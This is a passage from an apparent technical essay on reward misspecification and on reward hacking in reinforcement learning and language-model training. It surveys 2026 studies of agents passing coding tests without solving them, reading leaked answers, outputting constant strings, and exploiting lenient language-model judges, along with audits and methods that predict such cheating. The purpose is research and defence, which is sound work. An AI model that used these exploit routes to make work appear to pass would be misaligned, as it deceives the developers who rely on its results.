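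In larger tasks, the designer has to estimate the distance from samples. When Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 for a reward function that differed from the original only by potential-based shaping, although the true distance is 0. For one that rewarded the exact opposite, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates ranked the candidates sensibly, but 0.90 would have meant little without other estimates to compare it with.

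Both methods compare two reward functions, but a designer usually doesn't have the true one to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods or from different data and looking for clusters, reasoning that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This protects only weakly against conflation, because if all the raters look ahead, every method that assumes they don't will put value in the reward, and the resulting wrong reward functions will cluster together.

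A distance between reward functions is more useful when the designer follows the advice of Booth and colleagues and keeps the task definition separate from the training reward. The designer can then measure how far the added rewards move the training reward from the task definition. If the STARC distance is zero, the added rewards don't change the ranking of any two policies. This check can catch rewards for means that the designer added for training, but not any that were already in the task definition.

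### Why a low test error isn't enough

Developers who train a reward model on human choices usually test it on choices they held out of training. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward model with a low test error can still produce a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues had already explained that such a test gives no guarantee because it covers only the situations in the test data, and an agent that optimises the reward moves into different ones.

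In the three-state model, a learned reward can have a small average error on test data and still lead the trained agent to park at the means. Suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except at the means, where it is 1.3 instead of −1. An agent that makes round trips spends one step in 17 at the means, so the average error on its data is 2.3/17, or about 0.14, with rewards as high as 20. But under the learned reward, parking earns 1.3 per step and round trips earn 21.3/17, or about 1.25. The trained agent therefore parks, and the error is 2.3 on every step. If a round trip takes 200 steps, a learned reward of 0.11 at the means is enough to cause this, and the average error on the test data is below 0.006.

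Test data from the wrong source can be misleading for language models too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers, while training applies the reward model to whatever the current model writes. In experiments reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a common benchmark, correlated negatively with how much the reward model improved a language model. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that improvement much better. A designer who suspects that a means is being rewarded as an end can also add test runs that collect the reward for that means repeatedly.

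### Searching for exploits

In 2026, several developers tried to exploit their own training environments before or during training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the most systematic search before training. A "hack agent" looked for ways to pass coding tasks without solving them, starting from tricks that earlier models had used, such as installing a newer version of the software and copying the fix. It found many routes that the developers hadn't seen. They closed these and reran the agent until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

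The trained models still cheated occasionally, though Xiaomi reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout training. Each training step used about 25,000 runs, so 2% would be 500 runs per step. A grader gave confirmed cheats zero reward, which presumably helped keep the share low.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) also audited their 147 environments before launch, but found many kinds of problem only once agents were training. Every one to three days they searched 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for suspicious patterns and inspected the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment. By the end of the run they had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, many of them to repair crashes or faulty grading. The table lists the categories they count as reward hacks, and an environment can appear in more than one.

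| What the agent could exploit | Environments fixed | A rewarded means? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or hidden tests in the feedback | 60 | no |
| Solutions in files, version history or online | 14 | no |
| An existing program doing work meant to be new | 15 | no |
| Stored answers to public test cases | 2 | no |
| A constant answer that earns much of the score | 16 | no |
| Reward that grows with the number of tool calls, or passive play that earns as much as winning | 11 | partly |

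Only the last row includes anything like a means rewarded as an end. Using a tool helps an agent finish, but an agent rewarded for each call can keep calling the tool. The fix was to reward only the final result. The row also includes passive play that scores as well as winning, which is a different fault, so probably fewer than 11 environments rewarded a means.

Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that trivial policies score about zero. In one environment, where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly programs, printing "error" every time scored 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. The designer can easily adapt this check to rewarded means by writing one more trivial policy, which repeats the step with the highest reward and never finishes, and comparing its score with that of an honest run. This is a version of the loop comparison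 that works for tasks too large for a linear program.

A search for exploits may find nothing only because the attacker was weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests. An attack counted only if the code passed the tests and, when executed, behaved differently from the developers' fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The comparison with the developers' fix was needed because, when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of that fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct solution.

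Rajan also checked 873 solutions from an existing coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the real fix, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. One of these made an exception for the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checked.

Repairing the tests was harder than exploiting them. A language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 61.9% of these tests also rejected the correct fix. A model used as a judge classified seven vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

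Nearly all of these failures involve a faulty test of whether the end was achieved. Wrong code that passes the tests gets the full reward for a fix, so the agent doesn't need to collect rewards for intermediate steps. A developer could fix every such test and still have a reward function that rewards running the tests. Most of the searches would also miss an agent that reruns its tests forever, because it never submits anything that passes. Inspecting the highest-scoring sessions, as Zarov and colleagues did, is more likely to reveal such an agent.

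### Has anyone tested whether a check predicts the failure?

Exploits in general can be predicted before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced each worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to cheat, it first exploited the answer with the highest product. Ranking the answers by the judge's error rate alone identified the first exploit in only six of those runs.

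The model almost never produced these answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to do so at chosen rates. Without that step, no cheating appeared within 300 training steps. Cheating also appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in a group of attempts. A model should likewise be most drawn to a rewarded means on hard problems.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict when cheating takes over, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of all attempts cheat. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model on coding tasks with known loopholes, then applied it to eight training plans for a larger model. The typical error was 11.3%, and the predicted order of the plans correlated with the actual order at 0.85. The method works only if the developer has already let smaller models cheat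 in the same environment.

Neither study includes a reward for a means. No published study seems to have tested whether a check made before training predicts that an agent will settle for the means. The warning rule of Wang, Tang and colleagues, which compares reward with success, requires a trial run first. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest when they applied the rule about the highest-reward loop to 90 grid worlds, but they apparently derived the rule from the same worlds.

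In a fair test, researchers would record their predictions before training, as Lyu and colleagues did. The hungry-thirsty world would be a good first environment to test. It has at most 144 states, so the linear program is quick to solve, and Booth and colleagues have already trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for it.
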